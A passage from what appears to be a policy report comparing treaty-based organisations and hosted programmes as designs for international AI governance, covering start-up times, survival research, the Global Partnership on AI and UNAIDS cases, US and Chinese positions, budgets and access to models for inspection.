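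| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | 3 | Jul 2026 | Unconfirmed | Not known |

The High Seas Treaty protects marine life in waters beyond any country's control. It opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and received its sixtieth ratification 24 months later, on 19 September 2025, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. It took effect on 17 January 2026, after a required 120-day wait. At the same pace of 2.5 ratifications a month, an AI treaty that needed 40 would have them after 16 months.

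That estimate is optimistic, because campaigners pressed governments hard to ratify the ocean treaty and the treaty threatened few powerful domestic industries. But a high threshold did not deter governments from ratifying. Germany, Canada, Australia and three other countries ratified during one week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, bringing the total to 100 parties (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). It took two years to reach the first 60 parties and one more year to add the next 40.

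The treaty's first conference will therefore meet with at least 100 parties entitled to take part in setting its rules, while the World AI Cooperation Organization could hold its first Council session with three. For a body that needs wide acceptance, the extra two years might be worthwhile. In any case, governments had already spent eight years getting from the decision to negotiate the ocean treaty to an agreed text, more than three times as long as ratification took.

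The Council of Europe's convention on AI is evidence to the contrary. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council members. By August 2026 fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified, according to Magliveras, who cites the Council's official list of signatures.

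The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. Even if five governments had ratified it in August 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 December. It will therefore take at least as long as a convention that needed 60 ratifications, give or take a month.

A low ratification threshold helps only if some signatories want to move quickly. China wanted its Shanghai organisation to exist, had promised it a headquarters, and could provide one ratification itself. No government was in that position with the Council of Europe's convention. The convention also has more demanding domestic obligations, because parties must ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas members of the Shanghai organisation mainly agree to cooperate and pay.

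The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can hold it up. An AI inspectorate could be delayed in the same way if its treaty required ratification by the United States and China. If the treaty required neither to ratify, the inspectorate could start within a year or two but might have nothing important to inspect.

### Why some bodies start quickly

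The table of founding times shows that programmes avoid the wait between signature and entry into force, which has ranged from nine months to several decades. It does not show that choosing a host will make a given task quicker by a fixed amount, because eleven cases are too few and states did not assign the two forms at random.

Founders tend to choose forms that are easy to set up when the task is easy. None of the seven hosted bodies can inspect a site or bind a government. The IAEA, the only inspectorate, took more than eight years to carry out its first inspection, but its form did not cause the delay. The Soviet Union would have objected to safeguards just as strongly if the UN had run the IAEA as a programme.

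The comparison also depends on which output is counted. The IAEA gave technical assistance to developing countries long before 1962, and counting that as its first useful output would lower its figure by several years, bringing it close to WHO's. Both a treaty organisation and a joint programme can start training and advice fairly soon, so speed is a weak argument for either when governments want only training.

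Low ambition also explains much of the Shanghai organisation's pace. Its members did not have to agree on limits for AI models, access for inspectors or penalties. By contrast, OpenAI called in May 2023 for an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their use, and by December 2026, 43 months later, this had not led to treaty negotiations. The IAEA came into legal existence 43 months after Eisenhower's speech.

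Several of the quick starts had a single sponsor. Britain paid for the International AI Safety Report and housed its staff. China proposed and hosted the organisation in Shanghai and was the first to ratify its treaty. The first is a hosted project and the second a treaty organisation, so having a single sponsor seems to speed up both designs. In both, however, rivals may see the result as the sponsor's own instrument.

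The starting dates leave out private preparation, which makes some bodies look faster than they were. The health initiative appears to have gone from proposal to founding decision immediately, because its three agencies announced it only once they had agreed on it. Two of them had been working together in a focus group since 2018, and counting from then would lengthen its 24 months to about seven years. China's organisation also had a private phase, since 29 governments had to decide to sign the treaty before the ceremony. Treaties that governments negotiate in public over many sessions have no such hidden period, so the comparison makes them look slower than it should.

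The table omits proposals that never reached a founding decision, including the Baruch Plan and most of the 49 proposed AI institutions that Maas and Villalobos counted in 2023. If proposals for inspectorates fail more often than proposals for training programmes, the table understates how hard inspectorates are to set up.

A better test would compare two bodies with the same task, sponsor and membership, one hosted and one founded by treaty. No such pair exists for AI. The UN panel and the Shanghai organisation are the closest in time, and their texts were agreed after 11 and 12 months respectively. The panel then needed only the appointment of its members, while the organisation needed ratifications, a first Council session, a budget and a secretariat.

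Governments that need a treaty can still start work sooner by setting up a preparatory commission at the signing, as they did for WHO and the test-ban organisation. The test-ban commission had technical staff at work six months after its treaty opened for signature. Most of the hosted bodies took longer to reach that stage after their founding decisions.

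## Which design lasts longer

Supporters of a treaty organisation expect it to outlast a joint programme because its members owe dues and only they can close it. Political scientists have found that international organisations with more than 50 staff rarely cease to exist. But their studies cover treaty organisations and leave out nearly all joint programmes, so the findings don't show which design lasts longer.

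### Two centuries of closures

The widest count, by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at the University of Cambridge, covers 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. Debre and Dijkstra cite this figure in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2020) to show that closing international organisations is nothing new.

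To be included, a body needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It counted as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, another body replaced or absorbed it, or it was inactive for more than ten years.

| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor took over | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
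| It lapsed through inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with another body or joined one | 40 |
| Its treaty expired | 4 |

These categories account for 211 of the 218 organisations that ended. The 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them (22 per cent) ended within a decade of their founding. Those 47 make up 8 per cent of all 561 organisations, so more than nine in ten reached their tenth year.

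Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used survival analysis, which estimates how much a feature raises or lowers an organisation's risk of ending at any age. European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical and scientific bodies had a low risk, while security bodies had a high one. An AI inspectorate would be both a technical and a security body, so these results don't show whether its risk would be high or low. Organisations with many members also lasted longer, but this may be because successful organisations attract members. The analysis did not test secretariat size.

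Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, adds historical case studies and finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death. Debre and Dijkstra partly disagree, because in their data wars and economic crises mainly endanger organisations with few staff.

### The protection that staff give

Debre and Dijkstra drew a sample of 150 organisations from a list of 534. They balanced it by region and subject and made sure it included prominent bodies such as the UN, the EU and NATO. An organisation counted as alive if it had three members, a secretariat with an address, and a full meeting at least once every ten years. By 2014, 89 of the 150 were still alive and 36 had died. Another 16 had been succeeded by a new organisation, which Debre and Dijkstra call replacement, and 9 had become part of an existing one, which they call integration.

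They classed a secretariat as large if it had more than 50 permanent staff. Their statistical model, a Cox proportional hazards model, gives each feature a coefficient, which converts into a ratio of risks:

*risk for a large secretariat ÷ risk for a small one = e^coefficient*

For 1945 to 2014 the coefficient is −2.22, which means that a large organisation's risk of ceasing to exist in a given year was about 0.11 times (e^−2.22) that of an otherwise similar small one. If the small one's risk were 2 per cent, the large one's would be about 0.2 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.59 for the ratio. Over the whole period since 1815, the ratio is about 0.23.

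Debre and Dijkstra suggest that staff help an organisation last by brokering compromises between members, finding new work when the old work runs out, and looking for other money when a donor leaves. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and the agency lobbied other governments to pay more. The General Assembly created UNRWA by resolution, without a founding treaty, so the example suggests that staff might protect a joint programme in the same way.

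But governments also give large staffs to the organisations they most want to keep, so a large staff may reflect support rather than cause survival. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and claim only a relationship. The staff data are also weak, with exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations and most of the gaps among those that ended. Where they found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, they coded the organisation as small, which could exaggerate the link between having a small staff and ending. They checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations had changed size class, so staff cuts just before an organisation ended probably don't explain the result.

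Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. Three of them, the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and the Soviet bloc's economic council, ended after upheavals on the scale of a world war or the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, dealt with computing. Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to a fast-changing field and competition from UNESCO. A new AI organisation would face both problems even in peacetime.

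Organisations with strong powers, such as settling disputes or enforcing decisions, were less likely to be replaced, but having a large staff did not protect them. Replacement was more likely when members' voting records in the UN General Assembly diverged. An AI organisation that included both the United States and China would start with that disadvantage.

#### Clauses and votes

Negotiators often put flexible terms into a treaty to help the organisation last. Cihon and colleagues recommended such terms for an AI treaty, to make it less brittle. Debre and Dijkstra found that amendment clauses, withdrawal clauses and loosely worded mandates had no measurable effect on whether organisations survived. However, only about a quarter of the treaties they studied lacked an amendment or withdrawal clause, which makes any effect of these clauses hard to detect. Flexible terms might keep an organisation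 useful without making it last longer.

Majority voting was the one partial exception. Organisations that allowed it were more likely to die in their early years than those that required consensus, but they became safer after roughly ten years. Of the 60 organisations in the sample that allowed majority decisions, 12 died, at an average age of 15. The World AI Cooperation Organization would belong to this group because it can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails.

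### Alive in law, dormant in practice

An organisation that meets once every ten years can count as surviving in Debre and Dijkstra's data. This is a reasonable test of legal existence, but a government that relies on the organisation needs to know whether it still does its job.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure this for 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. All of them aimed at freer trade among their members, so she could compare them by the same measure. For each year, she first checked whether the organisation was active, using the *Yearbook of International Organizations*. She then compared how much its members traded with one another to an estimate based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial past.

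Suppose the estimate for a group of countries is $10 billion. If they trade $11 billion and their organisation meets that year, it is alive. If they trade $8 billion while the meetings continue, it is a "zombie", or dormant. An organisation that the yearbook omits or lists as inactive is dead for that year, whatever its members trade. (The amounts are invented.)

Gray counted each organisation once for every year and found about 52 per cent alive, 38 per cent dormant and 10 per cent dead. Dormant organisations can revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, held no full meeting between 1994 and 2012, and a dataset that recorded only its existence would not show the gap.

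Gray tested the quality of a secretariat's staff and their freedom to act, not the secretariat's size. Since nobody records staff quality directly, she estimated it from the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for living in the secretariat's city. The Southern African Development Community has its headquarters in Gaborone, where there was no extra pay. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, which has many of the same members, is in Lusaka, where the extra pay rose from 10 per cent in 1997 to 20 per cent in 2007. Gray reasoned that a good official who could choose would prefer Gaborone. For freedom to act, she used an existing score that runs from 0, for no independent institutions, to 5, for institutions that take the main decisions themselves.

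Organisations in less attractive cities were more likely to be dormant, and those whose officials had more independence in practice were more likely to be active. The model predicts that an otherwise average organisation in a city as unattractive as Georgetown, Guyana, where the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM is based, is about as likely to be dormant as active.

Trade is an imprecise measure of an organisation's worth, because members may trade little for reasons its secretariat cannot change. It also misses useful work in other areas. Gray notes that the Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeper. She therefore tested separately for work outside the original mandate, and her main results held.

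An AI organisation would need its own measure of output. For an evaluation body, this could be the share of major new models it tested before release. If that share fell from 80 per cent to 10, the body would be close to dormant, even if it still existed legally and met every year. Staff quality would matter at least as much as it does for a trade organisation, because AI companies compete for the same people.

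### The programmes that nobody counted

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded bodies created by existing organisations because they may begin and end for different reasons. That rule removes most hosted programmes. Debre and Dijkstra limit their findings to formal intergovernmental organisations, and Gray lists only organisations with a secretariat and regular meetings.

The closest evidence concerns informal bodies such as the G7. Debre and Dijkstra report that a study by Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal found these "remarkably durable". This suggests that a body can last without a treaty, but informal bodies often have no staff, budget or host, so evidence about them is a poor substitute for data on joint programmes.

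No comparable dataset on hosted partnerships or joint programmes seems to exist. A few well-known cases give a rough picture.

| Body | Time with its host | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Since 1988 | Still hosted |
| UNAIDS | Since 1996 | Its board kept it in 2026, with less than half its former staff |
| Gavi | 2000–2008 | Left to run its own administration |
| Global Fund | 2002–2008 | Left to run its own administration |
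| Global Health Workforce Alliance | 2006–2016 | Closed on schedule, and a WHO network followed |
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020–2024 | Merged into its host's AI work |

None of the six closed without another body taking up its work. But six cases are too few to estimate a survival rate, and these six are prominent. A small programme that ran out of money after three years would leave few records and probably wouldn't appear on a list like this one.

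### The Global Partnership on AI

The partnership began as a plan for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the climate panel. Canada promoted the plan during its 2018 G7 presidency, and France took it to the other leaders at the Biarritz summit during its 2019 presidency. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) dates both presidencies a year too early, but it describes in detail what went wrong afterwards.

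At Biarritz every G7 member except the United States supported the plan. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition without China. The Trump administration did not want the body associated with the climate panel, so its name changed from "panel" to "partnership". The administration also wanted the OECD to host the partnership so that it would work closely with the OECD's existing AI staff.

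The partnership launched in June 2020 with 15 members. The OECD housed the secretariat, but Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. They set up centres in Montreal and Paris to run the expert working groups. According to Brookings, the other members saw that the two founders controlled the substance of the work, and they felt little ownership of it. The OECD's AI specialists had no clear way to contribute.

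Having two centres also made funding difficult. A government can pay an international organisation fairly easily, but paying a centre that belongs to another government is nearly impossible. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Funding was therefore uncertain, and staff left often. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25 million to $35 million in all.

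The members and the experts never agreed on what the partnership was for. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere, and that the partnership should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that people could use. Meanwhile, the OECD wrote a definition of AI, devised a scheme for classifying AI systems and began tracking AI incidents. Experts who wanted to have an effect went there instead.

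Membership nevertheless grew to 29 countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. In July 2024 the OECD announced that the partnership would merge with its own AI work. The combined body kept the partnership's name and had 44 member countries, and the partnership's experts joined the OECD's network. It could draw on the OECD's regular dues as well as voluntary contributions. Brookings expected the merger to solve the partnership's problems, but published this forecast only two months after the announcement.

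The case is weak evidence against hosted programmes because the worst problems came from the parts the founders kept outside the host. A treaty would have steadied the budget by making dues compulsory. It would not have settled the dispute over purpose unless the negotiators had resolved it first, and guaranteed income might have kept the partnership going for years as a dormant organisation. Having a host made it easier to end the arrangement and keep the useful parts.

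### UNAIDS after October 2026

In September 2025, the UN Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS as part of wider UN budget cuts. Several countries and more than 1,000 non-governmental organisations objected, according to *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls* (2025), an article republished by EATG, a European HIV campaign group. At a special session in October 2025, the UNAIDS board stood by its earlier plan for a gradual transition, but the timetable remained in dispute.

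In December the board set up a working group to plan what would follow. It also divided the eleven cosponsors into two classes (UNAIDS, *Terms Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition and integration*, 2026). Six became lead cosponsors: WHO, UNICEF, the UN Development Programme, the UN's population and refugee agencies, and its Office on Drugs and Crime. The other five, including UNESCO and the World Bank, became affiliates. According to UNAIDS, by mid-2026 the working group had narrowed the options to a smaller secretariat, a hub hosted by the UN, or a merger, and had rejected closure that year.

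The board's vote of 26 October 2026 kept the programme and gave its tasks to different bodies. Cullinan reports the working group's plan:

- **The central secretariat** keeps leadership and advocacy, coordination, data and targets, and support for communities affected by HIV.
- **The cosponsoring agencies** become the main providers of technical work.
- **National institutions** gradually take over the work that UNAIDS does inside countries.
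- **Regional staff** help with monitoring, crises and exchanges between countries.

A transition team must now write an implementation plan with full costs. The board asked its chair to report the decision to the UN's Economic and Social Council. The executive director's term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to carry out the plan.

By the time the board voted, UNAIDS had cut its staff from 608 to 294, and only 19 of them worked at its Geneva headquarters. Its secretariat has a budget of $85.1 million for 2026. In November, health ministers from southern Africa warned that disruptive reform could endanger the goal of ending AIDS by 2030, according to UNAIDS (2026).

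The programme's survival fits Debre and Dijkstra's account. UNAIDS still had far more than 50 staff and allies among governments and campaigners. But the vote protected the programme's existence much better than its capacity. UNAIDS lost more than half its staff, yet a study that recorded only whether it existed would show no change between 2024 and 2026.

### When closing is not failing

In survival analysis, "failure" means the event under study. Debre and Dijkstra count replacement and integration as failures, as well as death. By this definition, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade "failed" when governments replaced it with the much stronger World Trade Organization.

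In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count, 101 of the 218 organisations that ended had a successor or joined another body. That leaves at most 117 of the original 561, or about 21 per cent, that ended with no record of either. This is a better estimate of how often an organisation's work stops than the 39 per cent of organisations that ended, although some successors will have neglected the work they took on.

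Some bodies close because they have finished their work. The Human Genome Project had no reason to continue after it announced in 2003 that it had completed its sequence. An AI programme could also have a task with an end point, such as writing a common method for testing whether models help people make biological weapons. Once national institutes had adopted the method, the programme could close and leave a standards body to maintain it. Inspecting frontier models has no end point, because developers keep releasing new ones.

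The non-governmental organisations on the UNAIDS board (the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation) made a related point when they opposed closure. Their *With the HIV response in crisis, UNAIDS must not be sunset* says that preserving UNAIDS "is not about protecting an institution" and that the HIV response needed its leadership and coordination. By that standard, closing UNAIDS would be a failure if no other agency could coordinate the response, but so would keeping it with a smaller secretariat that couldn't.

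Founders can make a handover safer by naming a successor at the start. For an AI body, they would also have to specify in the founding document who receives the body's unfinished evaluations and who may see companies' confidential test results after it closes. A treaty organisation needs such terms as much as a programme does, though its members may be slower to use them because they must agree to close it.

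The danger for either design is the gap between closing and handing over its work. If a monitoring body stops for a year, developers could release several generations of models that nobody outside the companies has tested, whereas a year's pause in a training programme would only delay its students.

### Data that would settle the comparison

A fair comparison would follow programmes and treaty organisations with similar tasks from the decision to found them. Starting when a treaty enters into force would leave out organisations whose treaties never did, and so make treaty organisations look more durable than they are. Researchers would need a yearly record of each body's staff, budget, meetings and output. When a body ended, they would also need to know whether it had finished its task, passed it on or abandoned it.

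Much of this information is probably in the annual reports and board papers of host agencies. Researchers would have to collect the records of small, forgotten programmes as carefully as those of UNAIDS. They would also have to account for governments choosing the form to suit the task.

There may be too few joint programmes to compare precisely how long the two designs last. Suppose 20 per cent of treaty organisations and 30 per cent of programmes became dormant or died within ten years. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need nearly 300 bodies of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If 50 per cent of programmes did, they would need about 40 of each. WHO listed only four hosted partnerships in 2024, so finding even 40 programmes would mean searching the records of many agencies over several decades.

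## Who joins, who pays and who grants access

An organisation can last for decades without the countries it most needs. An AI body would most need the United States and China, which have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The recent conduct of both governments suggests that they care more about what a body would have the power to do than about its legal form. Supporters of a treaty expect binding duties and dues to hold such countries to their promises, while supporters of a programme expect a lighter arrangement to persuade them to join. Both groups assume that the two governments care a good deal about legal form.

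### What the United States rejects and what it signs

The American government objects to international authority over AI in any form. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He repeated the point at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September 2026, at the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which France convened, he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

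A hosted programme would face the same objection. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue have no treaty, no dues and no powers over developers, yet the United States took part in the Geneva meeting only at working level. In November 2026 it objected to a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role in convening talks on civilian AI. A General Assembly committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

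That vote is a poor measure of support for an AI body, because many opponents had narrower complaints. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks took place. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

The United States does join non-binding agreements. It joined more than 80 countries, including China, in the New Delhi Declaration, according to MeriTalk. It also leads Pax Silica, a coalition formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who promotes the coalition, has said talks with allies continue on joint responses to some national security threats.

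Having a founding treaty does not determine whether the United States stays in a body. The United States left WHO, a treaty organisation, in January 2026. In the same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC, a hosted body with voluntary funding. The list did not include the IAEA, ICAO or the ITU, all treaty organisations with technical work that the US government values.

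### China's two tracks

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but it has founded a treaty organisation outside the UN system. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the Shanghai organisation as part of a push to shape technology governance beyond the UN. Xinhua reports that the founding agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter. This commitment allows China to present the organisation as a supplement to the UN.

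It is less clear what China would accept from a stronger body. Its July 2026 position paper on cyber governance calls for respect for "digital sovereignty" and for each country's right to choose its own path of technological development (ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026)). A body that trains officials and shares technology fits that principle, but foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories would be hard to reconcile with it unless American laboratories had to admit inspectors too.

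The American and Chinese governments have made more progress with each other than through any organisation. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

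The channel needs no founding treaty, secretariat or host. It could also stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for an attack, which is one of the most urgent jobs proposed for an AI body. But it gives neither side the right to check what the other reports, and smaller countries have no part in it.

### The 118 countries outside

The UN High-level Advisory Body sampled seven AI initiatives from outside the UN system, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7 ministers' statement of 2023 and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members (61 per cent), mostly in the global South, were party to none of them. Only the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan were party to all seven.

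The figure is a strong argument for a body with wide membership, but it is little help in deciding which form that body should take. It also overstates how isolated these countries are today, because it dates from 2024 and leaves out UN instruments such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

Mills (2026) argues in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that China is exploiting this gap. The Shanghai organisation offers excluded governments the chance to join as founding members. Admitting all 118 excluded governments to a common body would make its decisions more representative, but it would not bring in the companies that build the most advanced models, because their home governments were already included.

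### Whether a rival organisation gets in the way

The Shanghai organisation may make a common body less likely because each camp will ask countries to choose between them. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI opportunity. The draft said that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. It did not name China, and the State Department had not sent it when Reuters reported on it. A government that had given up American chips or investment to join the Shanghai body, or given up the Shanghai body to keep them, would find it harder to support a merger later. Each camp would also have officials whose jobs depended on keeping it separate.

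Rival clubs can exist alongside a common agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while leading opposing alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The present AI clubs also include fewer countries than their publicity suggests. In August 2026 the Shanghai organisation had 38 members and Pax Silica had 25 signatories. Kazakhstan was the only country known to be in both, so together they included 62 countries, and about 130 UN members were in neither. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, has since proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

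The right answer probably depends on the task. The two camps compete over whose chips, models and standards other countries adopt, so a common organisation for technology and development has become harder to imagine. They have less reason to compete over preventing accidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same four dangers, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems. It also cites Bessent's announcement in May of a planned protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Even if the two sides agree on the dangers, that does not mean they are close to agreeing on inspection.

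### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI took part (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised robust internal controls, independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and measures to keep their systems from hacking into other systems. The accord also covers oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

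Trump said he was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies had agreed by early December to hire their auditors by the end of that month, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

The accord may give outsiders a closer look at frontier models than any international body has had, and it took no negotiation between states. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no set penalty. Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation. Foreign governments get no right to the findings, and the accord does not cover developers in China.

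Audits could be useful to an international programme. A host agency could publish qualifications for auditors and a common format for their reports, and governments buying AI systems could then ask for audits that met the standard. This would require AI companies to cooperate and the US government to tolerate it, which is much less than a treaty would require.

### What the minimum budget would buy

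Brookings' minimum of $5 million to $7 million a year would pay for only a modest body, as some actual budgets show.

| Body | Yearly money | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| New body, Brookings' minimum | $5–7 million | Any, if guaranteed for five years |
| UNAIDS secretariat (2026) | $85.1 million | Voluntary contributions |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (2025) | About £66 million | One government |
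| Test-ban preparatory commission | About $130 million | Assessed contributions |
| IAEA nuclear verification (2026) | €171.4 million | Assessed contributions |

If each employee cost $200,000 a year in salary, travel and overheads, $6 million would pay for 30 people. That many staff could run a scientific panel with unpaid authors, or organise exercises and courses. At the same rate, 350 inspectors, as many as the IAEA has, would cost $70 million a year, excluding equipment and computing time.

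Even the larger sum is small compared with what AI companies spend. The Brookings minimum starts at $25 million over five years, the same amount OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave to one political committee in 2025, according to The Straits Times. The difficulty is finding money that donors cannot use to steer the work. According to Brookings, governments can pay for a new body by taking money from something else they already fund, which causes disputes at home, or rich countries and technology companies can provide it with conditions attached.

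Compulsory dues would spread the burden, and a worked example shows how much the absence of the largest powers would matter. Under the UN scale for 2025–27 the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. Suppose an AI body used that scale with every UN member inside. If the United States stayed out, the others would have to cover its share:

*increase for the others = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.22) − 1 ≈ 28 per cent*

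A state with a 5 per cent share of a $6 million budget would pay about $385,000 instead of $300,000. If the body cost $130 million, like the test-ban commission, the same state's bill would rise from $6.5 million to $8.3 million. If China also stayed out, the increase would be about 72 per cent. Other governments could afford these sums if they wanted the body enough, but they could not replace the two countries' AI companies.

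### When the largest payer leaves

Dues do not always provide steady income, as the American departure from WHO shows. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country met its financial obligations for the current year. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later with about $260 million unpaid, which WHO had no means of collecting.

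WHO's members reduced the proposed budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the organisation planned to reduce its staff by almost a quarter. But the members also raised their dues by 20 per cent in May 2025. UNAIDS had no dues to raise when the United States, its largest donor, froze foreign aid in early 2025, and it later cut its staff by more than half.

The contrast between UNAIDS and WHO gives some support to treaty funding, but less than it seems to. UNAIDS depended far more on American money than WHO did, and its board was already planning a smaller programme. WHO also gets most of its income from voluntary contributions, so assessed dues protected only part of that income.

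A hosted programme can suffer when either its own donors or its host's donors leave. A partnership inside WHO, for example, might keep all its donors and still wait longer for contracts and legal advice because WHO is dismissing the people who provide them.

The UN's own cash shortage has the same effect on its AI work. Member states owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, with the United States owing most of it, and in January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". A state normally loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach two years' dues, a penalty that a powerful government can tolerate for some time. The Assembly set the 2026 regular budget at $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent below the previous year's.

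The scientific panel and the Dialogue must rely on existing UN resources, so they compete for this shrinking budget with everything else the Secretariat does. According to EconoTimes, Zambia abstained in the November committee vote because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Some of the 118 countries that the meeting is meant to include may therefore not attend because they lack travel funds.

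### Getting access to a model

International law binds states, so an international body, whether a new organisation or a joint programme, has no authority over a private company until a state grants it. Without that authority, its inspectors would need the company's permission to enter a data centre. Nighat Dad, a digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

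National AI safety institutes have gained access to models through agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from both companies. In return, governments can offer developers help, including classified knowledge of weapons risks that a developer could not safely test for alone. But the institutes had limited time for testing and could not stop a release, and the developers could end the arrangement.

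The companies have been less forthcoming with the UN. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had called for governments to act together and then "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at UN discussions. However, figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the more than 40 founding members of an ITU commission on beneficial uses of AI. Joining an advisory commission carries little risk for a company compared with opening an unreleased model to foreign evaluators, which could expose its secrets.

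A hosted programme with good engineers could already test many Chinese models without an agreement, because anyone can download them once developers have released them. However, this access comes too late to prevent a dangerous release, and it may narrow. The Jerusalem Post reports that Beijing is considering restricting overseas access to some of its leading models.

National or regional law can require developers to grant access, rather than relying on their consent. The EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them, including their source code, and fine developers that refuse. The law applies to American companies because they want to sell in Europe. It would not apply to a developer that stayed out of the European market or kept its best model for internal use.

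A treaty could require every party to pass such a law and to let the same international inspectors use it. Developers might resist less if their foreign rivals had to open their models on the same terms. The treaty could also require states to prosecute inspectors who leaked secrets. A change of government or a lapsed contract would not end the inspectors' access.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent here than nuclear safeguards, because the United States and China have both accepted it and admit inspectors to commercial chemical plants. It also shows how national law can limit the access a treaty grants. Under American law, inspectors need the owner's consent or a judge's warrant, and they may not send samples to laboratories abroad. The president may also refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Congress attached similar conditions to an AI treaty, evaluators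 might have to work on the developer's machines without taking away a copy of the model. They could still do useful tests, but if the president could refuse any inspection, other governments would still rely on American goodwill, much as they do now.

### Evidence that form matters less than a few states' support

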